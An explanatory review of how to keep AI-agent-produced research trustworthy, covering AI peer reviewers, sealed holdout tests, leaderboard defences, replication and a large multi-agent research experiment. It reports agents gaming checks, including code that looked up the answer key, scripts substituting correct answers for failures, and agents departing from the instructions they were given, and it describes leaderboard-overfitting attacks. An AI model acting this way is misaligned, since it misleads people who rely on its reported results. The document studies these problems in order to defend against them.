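Depending on the trick, the o3 reviewer flagged integrity concerns in 26% to 51% of the papers, and still gave a passing score to 26% to 52% of those it flagged. The other two reviewer models rarely flagged concerns.

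Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the additional accepted papers may have been real, but the warnings did not make the reviewers stricter overall.

Software could refuse to accept any plan while a concern is unresolved. Jiang and colleagues recommend a similar rule for journals, with a senior reviewer who can override it. The drawback is the number of false alarms. In the test with explicit instructions, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

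The choice of AI reviewer can matter as much as the quality of the paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report on a conference where AI systems were the lead authors and the first reviewers. Three models scored 253 papers from 1 to 6, and a paper needed an average of 4.0 to advance. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2, so a paper of average quality would have advanced if Gemini had been the only reviewer.

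Human experts then read the 79 papers that advanced, without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.9 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results. The experts read only papers that had scored well, so we can't tell from this conference how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

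More recent models seem better at making individual criticisms. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60% of the criticisms from an agent running GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Common weaknesses of the AI reviewers included a poor grasp of subfield conventions and overstating minor issues.

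Kim and colleagues also found that criticisms overlapped by 21% between pairs of AI reviewers, but only 3% between pairs of human reviewers. The overlap may partly reflect that the models all found the most important faults, but it also suggests that they may miss the same ones. Three reviewers who each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time will all miss it in 2.7% of plans if their errors are independent, and in 30% if they always fail together.

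Having the agents debate may not help much. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (2026), researchers ranked three AI reports on their own economics papers, 44 papers in all. They preferred a report that one model wrote in a single pass to reports from two debate systems, one of which used about thirty times as many tokens. An AI judge from another model family would have ranked that system first, so a store should be wary of letting one AI system choose its reviewers.

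### From judging papers to judging plans

All of these tests used finished papers, but a plan is in some ways easier to judge. The most successful trick in Jiang and colleagues' study was to claim huge gains, which an agent can hardly do before it has any results. The agent could still fabricate a pilot study, but if the store keeps logs, its operators could ask for the pilot's records.

Other weaknesses of reviewing finished papers probably carry over to reviewing plans. An agent can try to win approval by planning to compare its method only with weak baselines, justifying a small sample with an impressive-looking calculation, or writing well. A reviewer that flatters authors will presumably also do so when it reviews a plan.

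A plan's reviewer also has to notice what is missing, such as a control condition or a strong competing method. The models in Waks and Glocker's test rarely flagged omissions. A checklist should help because it makes the reviewer look for each item. Chambers and Tzavella provide questions that would suit an AI reviewer, such as whether the expected effect is realistic, whether the plan separates finished work from future work, and whether each statistical test matches a stated hypothesis.

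Researchers could test AI reviewers directly with fairly little effort. They could take sound plans, plant one fault in a copy of each, such as an easy benchmark or too small a sample, and measure the share of faults the reviewers find and the share of sound plans they reject. A store would need these two rates before it let AI reviewers accept plans on their own.

### Whether reviewers can pick out true hypotheses

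Reviewers could also improve the store by rejecting unpromising hypotheses. If review doubled the share of true hypotheses among those that agents test, from 10% to 20%, then 1,000 tests would give 160 true findings and 40 false ones, and the share of findings that are true would rise from 64% to 80%. Perfect power would raise that share only to 69%, by detecting all 100 true hypotheses in the original example.

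To achieve this, reviewers would have to accept plans for true hypotheses 2.25 times as often as plans for false ones, for example by accepting 90% of plans for true hypotheses and 40% of plans for false ones. At those rates, agents would need to submit about 2,200 plans to have 1,000 accepted.

The closest evidence comes from attempts to predict which published findings will replicate. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* describes SCORE, a programme that tested three automated prediction methods and found none consistently effective. Jones (2026), reporting on the project for *Nature*, writes that people scored 76% to 78% at best, and that newer AI systems are doing far better than earlier ones.

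If reviewers could judge plans with 77% accuracy, for true and false hypotheses alike, the share of true hypotheses among the plans they approve would rise from 10% to about 27%, more than the example requires. But the forecasters in SCORE judged finished findings and could use clues such as the statistical strength of the result. Reviewers of plans would have fewer clues, so their accuracy would probably be lower.

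Strict selection would also work against the aim of recording null results. Reviewers who accept only plausible hypotheses will reject some surprising ones that are true, and the store will contain no results that reveal the mistake. One remedy is to accept a small random sample of the sound plans that reviewers consider implausible. The results would show how often the reviewers are wrong and add null results on ideas that other agents are likely to have too.

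## Testing the result on data the agent could not tune to

A frozen plan protects a store only if the agent fixed it before seeing any results, and the store can rarely be sure of that. A sealed test does not depend on what the agent did beforehand, because the store keeps part of the data where the agent cannot reach it. The agent can search the rest freely. When it submits its finished claim, the store tests the claim once on the sealed part. A gain that came from luck in the searched data would appear again only by chance.

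### One look at sealed data

Suppose the store has 1,600 mathematics problems of the same kind. It gives the agent 800 at random and seals the rest. The agent tries as many prompts as it wants, then submits its code and a claim, for instance that prompt B beats prompt A. The store runs both prompts on the sealed problems and calculates the accuracy itself. Because the agent submits code rather than answers, it never needs to see those problems.

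In the running example, agents that keep the best of five analyses submit 100 true findings and 204 false ones. The store tests each finding once, with 80% power and a 5% threshold, and accepts it only if the effect is significant and in the claimed direction. Of the 100 true findings, 80 pass. A false finding tests significant 5% of the time, but half of those results point the wrong way, so only about 5 of the 204 pass. The share of true results rises from 33% to 94%. Frozen plans raise it only to 64%, even if every agent follows them. Part of the difference arises because each finding has now passed two tests on separate data.

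The sealed test rejects 20 true findings by chance, so it is tempting to let agents revise their claims and try again.

| Looks at the sealed data, best one kept | True findings | False findings | Share of true results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 5 | 94% |
| 2 | 96 | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 100 | 24 | 80% |
| 10 | 100 | 46 | 69% |
| 50 | 100 | 146 | 41% |

A second look is arguably worthwhile because it adds 16 true findings and 5 false ones, but a third adds only about 3 true findings and 5 more false ones. After ten looks, the sealed test is little better than a frozen plan.

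### What an agent can learn from its scores

The table treats each look as an independent test. If the store returns exact scores, the agent can use them to design its next attempt, and the damage can grow much faster than the table shows.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that exploits this. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows nothing about them submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. It discards every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of the rest. Each remaining set matches the hidden answers slightly better than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The best single set would score about 52.6%, but the vote would score about 61%. The agent would still score only about 50% on new questions.

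With *n* test examples, the error from picking the best of *k* attempts fixed in advance grows in proportion to √(log *k*/*n*). If attempts depend on earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore calls the guarantee of an ordinary held-out test exponentially worse in this case.

An analyst can also tune a result to held-out data without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 20,000 records, each with 10,000 variables and a random label. Half of the records were used for training and the other half were held out. The simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out half was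 over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the held-out half to choose the variables, a check that looks like good practice. The paper adds that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have solved the problem.

A store can prevent much of this by answering only "pass" or "fail" and closing the test at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the agent could have written down its whole sequence of attempts in advance. The chance of a false pass in ten attempts is then at most ten times the chance in one. In the running example this limit is 25%, close to the 22% used to calculate the table's 46 false findings. The answers give the agent little help in improving its method, but an entry check does not have to provide any.

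### A holdout that agents can use many times

Some agents will need feedback while they work, and collecting new data for every question would be expensive. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. It reveals detailed information about the holdout only when the agent has overfitted, that is, fitted quirks of the training data that do not hold elsewhere. It works as follows:

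1. The agent asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of its current method.
2. The algorithm calculates this average on the training data, which the agent can see, and on the holdout, which it cannot.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training average.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
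5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The agent could have calculated the training average itself, so in the third step it learns only that the two averages roughly agree. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. Here the noise limits what the agent can learn about individual holdout records by asking repeated questions.

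Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin of the true value in the wider population, however the agent chooses its questions. For *m* questions, a margin τ, a failure probability β and a budget *B*, the holdout needs on the order of ln(*m*/β)/τ² × √*B* examples, up to a further logarithmic factor. The first factor, ln(*m*/β)/τ², is roughly the number of examples that would be needed if the agent fixed all its questions in advance. An agent can therefore ask an enormous number of questions if it rarely overfits.

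In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy result. When 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, an analyst using Thresholdout could still build a good classifier.

The proof gives little practical protection, however, because its constants are large. The theorem would require about 70 million held-out examples to guarantee answers within five points for 1,000 questions, with a budget of ten and a 5% chance of failure. The experiments used only 10,000, with a threshold of four points and less noise than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's values for direct use. A store with a normal-sized test set would therefore rely on simulations.

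The threshold also limits how small a gain the answers can reveal. An error of four points may not matter when an agent claims a gain of eight, but it would hide a gain of one. Thresholdout therefore seems most useful during development, with a separate sealed set for the final claim. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers an alternative for that final step that covers more kinds of hypothesis and needs no special analysis for each.

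### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for Kaggle, a platform where teams compete to build the most accurate model and can submit many times. Kaggle showed participants their scores on part of the hidden data and used the rest for the final ranking. This protected the final ranking but not the public scores, which teams could still overfit. The Ladder limits what each submission reveals:

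1. It scores the new submission on the hidden data.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a set step, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise it publishes the previous best again.

Suppose the best accuracy so far is 70% and the step is one point. A submission that scores 71.4% receives the answer 71%, while submissions that score 70.6% and 40% both receive the answer 70%. The agent therefore learns nothing from most random guesses and cannot collect the slight advantages that the majority-vote attack needs.

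The Ladder sets no limit on the number of submissions. With a suitable step, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). The guarantee does not cover submissions that do not improve on the best score. Blum and Hardt accept this limitation because other researchers had shown, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than *n*² adaptive submissions.

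The bound from this proof is also loose, allowing an error of more than 20 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test examples. The Ladder did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step by requiring an improvement of more than one standard error. Under an attack modified to exploit the Ladder, its published scores were off by no more than expected from picking the best of the random guesses. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, its ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's.

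The guarantee is harder to maintain when one operator controls many agents. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so extra accounts bring no advantage.

A store would also have to be careful about publishing several measures. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a submission can then be the best in many different ways, depending on how much weight each measure gets. With a fixed number of measures, the required test set size still grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of measures grows in proportion to that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number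 of submissions. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question. They then combined the successful rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the combined rule ranked first on the reused data but not on the held-out data in 49% of trials. The figure was 95% when the leaderboard showed the scores on every task for any submission that no earlier one had beaten across the board. Ordinary developers do not submit thousands of random rules, and it is unclear how often they run into this problem. For an entry check, the safest choice is to return a verdict on one primary outcome, fixed in advance.

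### How much real benchmarks wore out

Researchers tuned their models to the same popular test sets for a decade, which in theory should have made those benchmarks useless years ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions given to the people who labelled the images. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equalled about five years of progress.

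Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older models did. If overfitting to the old test sets explained the drop, newer models should have lost more, because they had more opportunity to adapt to those sets. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could almost recover the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest images they had collected.

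Later studies mostly reached the same conclusion. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which other researchers observed no overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of substantial overfitting. The Kaggle study is stronger evidence than the new image collections because the competition organisers had fresh data from exactly the same source. One likely reason for the limited overfitting is that models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions amount to fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

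Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set inflates accuracy. They trained 36,000 models for five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and compared choosing the best on a separate validation set with choosing it on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every task, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. In the two image tasks, the two methods picked equally accurate models in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because they chose the same settings. When every model was tuned on the test set, the ranking of the models barely changed.

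These results suggest that a strict limit of one look is excessive for an ordinary benchmark ranking, but they are less reassuring about agents' papers. A store has to check whether a particular gain is real, and many claimed gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Fregonara and colleagues also note that a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data. This is likely to happen when an agent compares its new method with an old one. The agents in AgentRxiv also rewrote their methods as well as adjusting settings, so they had far more ways to fit a test set.

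### What agents' searches lose on new data

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Shin (2026) tested agents that could make such changes. He adapted the loop from autoresearch, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A person writes the instructions and a fixed evaluation program, and the agent may edit only one script. The agent changes the script, runs the evaluation, keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise reverts it. A log records every attempt. Shin added a final test on data not used in the search.

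The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. A simple average of the forecasts is famously hard to beat. An existing method drops some forecasters and moves the others' weights towards equality, but nobody had found a good way to choose its two settings in real time. Shin asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to find a rule for choosing them. Three separate runs made 661 attempts in total, all scored on the same 65 quarters up to the end of 2016. He assembled the data for the next 36 quarters, from 2017 to 2025, only after the search.

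The table gives the change in forecast error compared with the simple average.

| Method | Data used in the search | New data | New data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method from the original study that did best on the search data | 8% lower | 3% lower | 2% higher |
| Run 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower | 14% lower |
| Run 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower | 26% lower |
| Run 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher | 17% higher |

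On the full set of new data, the first two runs lost more than half of their gains, and the third became worse than the simple average. The original study's method also lost more than half of its gain, so the problem is not limited to agents. None of the improvements on new data was statistically significant. But Shin warns that the test had low power with so few quarters, so the results do not show that the gains were illusory.

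The search scores would have been a poor guide to which run to trust. Run 3 beat Run 1 during the search but did much worse on new data. One of Run 3's later additions, which blended in a second forecasting method, appears to have improved its search score while making its forecasts on new data worse. A rule in Run 2 that corrected for recent errors also looked like possible overfitting, but it accounted for most of that run's gain on new data. Without the rule, Run 2's error on new data was only 1% lower than the simple average's.

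The final test still leaves some room for selection, because a reader who adopts Run 2 for doing best on the new data is choosing the best of three. Its 19% is therefore probably somewhat too high. When Shin rebuilt the data from current sources, with revised growth figures, Run 3 went from 9% worse than the simple average to 4% better. Such a large shift suggests that Run 3's result is weak evidence of whether it beats the simple average.

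The test also does not show whether an agent answered the question it was given. Shin had told the agents not to combine the existing method with others. All three eventually departed from that method to some extent, and Run 2 replaced it with a ranking of forecasters. A store that checked only the sealed score would have accepted Run 2's rule as a solution to the original problem. The log showed when each run changed its approach, which is another reason to require it with every submission.

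### Holding out a model that does not exist yet

Sealing the data gives less protection when the data are public and the agent's choices concern a language model. Many studies now use a model to label text, and an agent can reword the prompt until the labels support its conclusion. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose holding out the model instead:

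1. The researcher settles the whole procedure, using models that already exist.
2. The researcher preregisters the procedure, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to appear.
4. The researcher runs the preregistered analysis on that model.

An agent cannot secretly test its prompt on a model that nobody has released. The rule for which models are eligible must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the agent could reject a model whose results are inconvenient. The rule might name certain model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. It must also state what happens if a model gives too many unusable answers.

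Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews were written by people or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so presumably none were written by AI. In the second, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No intervention took place between the two days, and the second day was lower in about half of the pairs, but a dishonest researcher could still try to show that a diet programme had worked.

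The researchers ran both tasks on models from four providers with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They checked whether each successful combination worked again on the next model to be released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and in 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%).

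They also followed their own protocol, preregistering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Of the seven combinations that had worked on the model released just before the preregistration, six failed on Grok 4.20. The exception was a high-temperature setting for the diaries, where the share of answers favouring the second day rose from 54% to 58%.

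Some hacks survived several releases. Adding a few worked examples to the diary prompt pushed four consecutive models over the threshold. Putting ten reviews into one prompt produced 3% false AI labels with Claude Opus 4.6 and 13% with the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks if a researcher deliberately picked the most promising combination, and at least 50% if eligible models all came from one provider, although some of these groups were very small.

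The thresholds make these figures hard to translate into a false positive rate. A model that answered the 100 diary questions by coin toss would choose the second day at least 53 times in 31% of runs, so the 27% of diary hacks that carried over is about what chance might produce. This suggests the search gave little advantage once the model changed, which is what the protocol should achieve. But it also means many of the "hacks" were weak to begin with. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the diary results reached that.

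If a store accepted false findings at the same 27% rate, it would accept about 55 of the 204 in the running example, compared with 5 in the sealed test. A stricter threshold would presumably reduce this number. The protocol does not seem to make real effects harder to detect, at least in the diary task. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as the same model did on a second attempt.

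Waiting holds agents back more than it does people, because agents work much faster. The median wait for the next eligible model would have been about ten days. A store could list results that are awaiting a test as provisional, and test them together whenever a suitable model appears. Testing on a new model works best for claims about language models in general, because a true finding about one model may fail on the next if the new model behaves differently.

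Using a newer model without preregistering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and an agent could easily try hundreds. The evidence so far covers only two tasks, each with two possible answers.

### Keeping the data sealed

A sealed test fails if information about the held-out data reaches the agent. Luo and colleagues found no clear case of such leakage, but an agent with internet access may be able to download the held-out data. Shin recommends keeping this data out of the agent's workspace, restricting which files the agent can open and switching off its internet access during the search.

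These precautions do not remove what the language model learned in training. In Shin's study, the later growth figures were absent from the workspace, but Opus 4.6 may have known how the euro area's economy developed after 2016. An agent could use such knowledge without leaving any sign in its code. Shin therefore calls the final test a guardrail and not proof. A store can reduce this risk by writing new questions or waiting for events that happen after the model's training ended.

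The store's own entries can also leak information about a sealed set. If they include exact scores on the set, agents that read them can adapt their methods to it, even if each agent can test on it only once. The store should therefore count tests across all agents and replace the set after a certain number.

### When the sealed data are unusual

Even a sealed test can mislead if its data do not match the claim. The two parts of a random split share the same quirks because they come from the same source. A method that works only on the multiple-choice format of one benchmark would pass a sealed test on other questions from that benchmark. The source matters so much that when Recht and colleagues tried to copy two datasets faithfully, they still ended up with harder images. If an agent claims that a method works on new sources, the sealed data must come from a new source.

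Splitting the data by date is closer to how people use forecasts, but a single event can dominate the later period. The four quarters of 2020, when the pandemic struck, account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error over Shin's 36 new quarters. His main comparison therefore largely measured how well each method forecast 2020. He also reported the results without that year, and a store could require the plan to include such a breakdown.

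### When there is no data to spare

Sealing half of a dataset leaves less data for both the search and the test. If a test on all the data has 80% power, a test on half of it has only about 51%. If agents in the running example keep the best of five analyses on one half and the store tests the result once on the other, the store would accept about 49 true findings and 5 false ones. About 91% of its findings would be true, but it would miss about half of the true hypotheses. Running one preregistered analysis per hypothesis on all the data would produce 80 true findings and 45 false ones.

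If further work will build on a store's entries, the smaller and more reliable set of results is probably better. An agent studying a rare disease might reasonably make the opposite choice, because missing a real effect could do more harm than following a false lead. It would then need an analysis plan fixed in advance, and the store should mark the result as not having passed a test on separate data.

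For some questions, only future data are certain to be data the agent could not tune to. There is only one record of past recessions, and researchers have already studied it many times. Collecting enough new data for a test as long as Shin's would take nine years. Until then, the store can keep the exact code and its prediction and label the claim exploratory.

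## Rerunning and replicating the work independently

A sealed test shows whether a method works on unseen data, but it runs the agent's own code. If that code differs from what the paper describes, the method can pass even though the paper misleads the agents that read it. Someone else has to repeat the work to find this kind of mistake. How much a repeat reveals depends on how much of the original study it changes.

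### From the same code to a different team

A plain rerun repeats the experiment unchanged. Stricter checks replace the random seeds, the code or the data, and the strictest also replace the model or have people do the work.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can still miss | What the original agent has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, same data | Figures invented in the write-up; runs that the paper reports but the code never makes | Figures written into the code; a lucky choice of analysis | Code, data, and exact versions of software and models |
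| Same code, new random seeds | A score picked from many runs of one method | A prompt that happens to suit these problems | The seeds it used and the number of runs it made |
| New code, same data | Bugs, figures written into the code, and methods that differ from the paper | A lucky analysis that the paper describes accurately | A complete description, including every setting |
| New code, new data | Gains that came from luck or tuning | Errors that both agents make | A claim precise enough to show which new data would test it |
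| Another model family | Errors peculiar to the original agent's model | Errors common to many models | Instructions that do not depend on one model's tools |
| A human team | Errors common to language models; mistaken interpretations | Errors that people also make; anything the team has no time to examine | A record that people can read |

New seeds matter because a language model's accuracy varies between runs. If the accuracy of prompt B has a standard deviation of one point across runs, an agent that runs it ten times and reports the best score will overstate the prompt's accuracy by about 1.5 points on average. A rerun with the best run's seed may reproduce the inflated score, but most runs with other seeds will score lower.

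Rewriting the code can reveal an unfair comparison. The original program might allow three retries for each answer under prompt B and only one under prompt A, although the paper never mentions retries. A second agent working from the paper would probably treat the two prompts equally, and B's advantage over A would shrink. This agent should not read the original code first, because it may copy the mistake.

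In the running example, agents that keep the best of five analyses submit 100 true findings and 204 false ones. All of them pass a rerun of the same code on the same data, so the share of true findings stays at 33%. Rewriting the code doesn't change this if the paper accurately describes the analysis the agent kept. In a replication on new data with 80% power, 80 true findings and about 5 false ones pass, which raises the share to 94%, the same as one sealed test.

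Reruns are more useful against invented results. If agents run one analysis per hypothesis but turn one in ten negative results into a positive one, 39% of the findings are true. If they invent the positive results in the write-up, rerunning the analyses catches them and brings the share back to 64%.

### What agents leave out

Every check in the table depends on material from the original agent, and much of it tends to be missing. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, examined 24 systems that carry out research. It found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records of what the system did) needed to reproduce a run. With only 24 systems, one more release would raise either figure by about four points, but the gap between them is 45 points.

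A checker who doesn't have the random seeds needs many runs to tell a fault from ordinary variation. Without traces, nobody can see how many analyses the agent tried, or whether the paper's numbers came from the experiment. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of papers that leading agents wrote on open research problems, which found that most of them reported results that did not trace back to the logs.

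Human authors also leave gaps in the code they release. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen conference papers with their code. Of these papers, 87 released code, but the agent found that only 8 included the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code or code that did not match the paper.

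Each discrepancy went through a second pass, meant to disprove it, before the agent reported it. Eleven machine-learning researchers then examined 120 of the reported discrepancies and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial. So the reported discrepancies are mostly real, but the researchers' review doesn't measure how many the agent missed. It also doesn't measure how many of the papers' conclusions were false, because the agent inspected the code and did not repeat the full experiments.

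*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that methods sections often omit parameters an agent would need to replicate the work. It discusses machine-readable records that could accompany papers, but warns that human experts may be unable to understand long agent logs. Storing only such logs would help the checking agents but make it harder for the human team to carry out the final check in the table.

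### The alphaXiv experiment

*A Society of AI Scientists*, posted by the paper-discussion platform alphaXiv on 19 November 2026, followed a large community of agents that checked each other's work. Its leaders include Samuel Schmidgall, who also co-wrote *AgentRxiv*. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. The experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then to all 35. People provided hardware, budgets and research topics, and were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents.

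About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. They also recorded the source output file for each of 1.92 million figures they reported. The experiments mostly trained or examined fairly small open-weight language models, which made it practical to check results by running code.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publishing them. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Across all studies, 22.6% reported support for their main hypothesis, well below even the 44% that Scheel and colleagues found in psychology's registered reports.

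Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved output, and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that those papers reported their output accurately, but the audits would have missed any fault in the experiments that produced that output.

The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated it as proof that no effect existed. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors from a service that had limited their requests and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A rerun might well have reproduced that pattern if the service was still limiting requests.

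The experiment has not undergone peer review. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, so some agents may have had more help than the study suggests. It also says that the agents supplied code, original data and instructions for reproducing their results. Maier lists manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat messages in the public archive. Neither account lists complete run logs, which outsiders would need to count the analyses an agent tried before settling on one.

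### What reviewers missed by reading

In the final week of the experiment, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews at a cost of $52.65. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) says that the journal's referees examined the code and reran experiments. Maier's more specific account suggests that some referees read only the text.

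When the referees ran out of credit for using the models and had to stop, an agent editor instead read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

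About a hundred seconds after the editor warned the other agents, one of them audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer significant, so the agent withdrew the paper. Rerunning the same code would probably have reproduced the 91.7%, because the leak was part of the experiment. Someone had to inspect the code to find the leak, then run a corrected version to measure its effect.

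Text-only referees had trouble telling a fault from an honest description of it. They identified the fault in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If a store rejected papers on such objections, it would penalize authors who admitted a weakness almost as often as those who hid it.

According to Maier, a guest editor at the journal turned 276 criticisms by referees into scripts and ran them on the data that accompanied the papers. Soha reports that checking important criticisms against code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These cases are criticisms rather than papers, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the papers were wrong.

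| Referee's rating of the criticism | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The figures count criticisms, and several may concern the same paper. The referees also chose where to object, so they were checking the places where a fault was most likely. The 49% is therefore not an error rate for the journal's submissions or for the 936 studies. The scripts may also contain mistakes, so some of the overturned conclusions could be sound.

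The result is more informative about reviewers. About half of the major criticisms overturned the headline finding, so a store needs to test a criticism before acting on it. The referees' ratings had some value, but a store that tested only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a headline finding.

The study also compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, which saw the text without the authors' names, scored the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour and for matching claims to evidence. The whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. The other 34 did no better than the human authors. These scores are doubtful evidence for building replication into the work, because all 21 configurations of text-only judges that the study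 tested failed a simple check involving text with scrambled words.

The agents seem to have built on each other's work less than one might expect. Chains of citations were no deeper than in a random baseline, so this experiment provides little evidence about how far an error would spread in a store where agents depend on earlier papers. In their largest research area, continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills), 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, benchmark, phenomenon or similar contribution, compared with 90% of human papers from major conferences.

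### Agents rerun conference papers

In July 2026 SAI, a company that checks research, used agents to audit all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the top 0.7% of submissions. The agents extracted each paper's claims, downloaded its code, models and data, reran experiments where they could, and compared the output with the paper.

Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that, of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, AI agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 and more than 80% in only eight. 机器之心's Chinese article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) gives the same two counts but says they come from 105 completed reproductions. The difference hardly matters, because the share of papers above 80% is 9% with a total of 92 and 8% with a total of 105.

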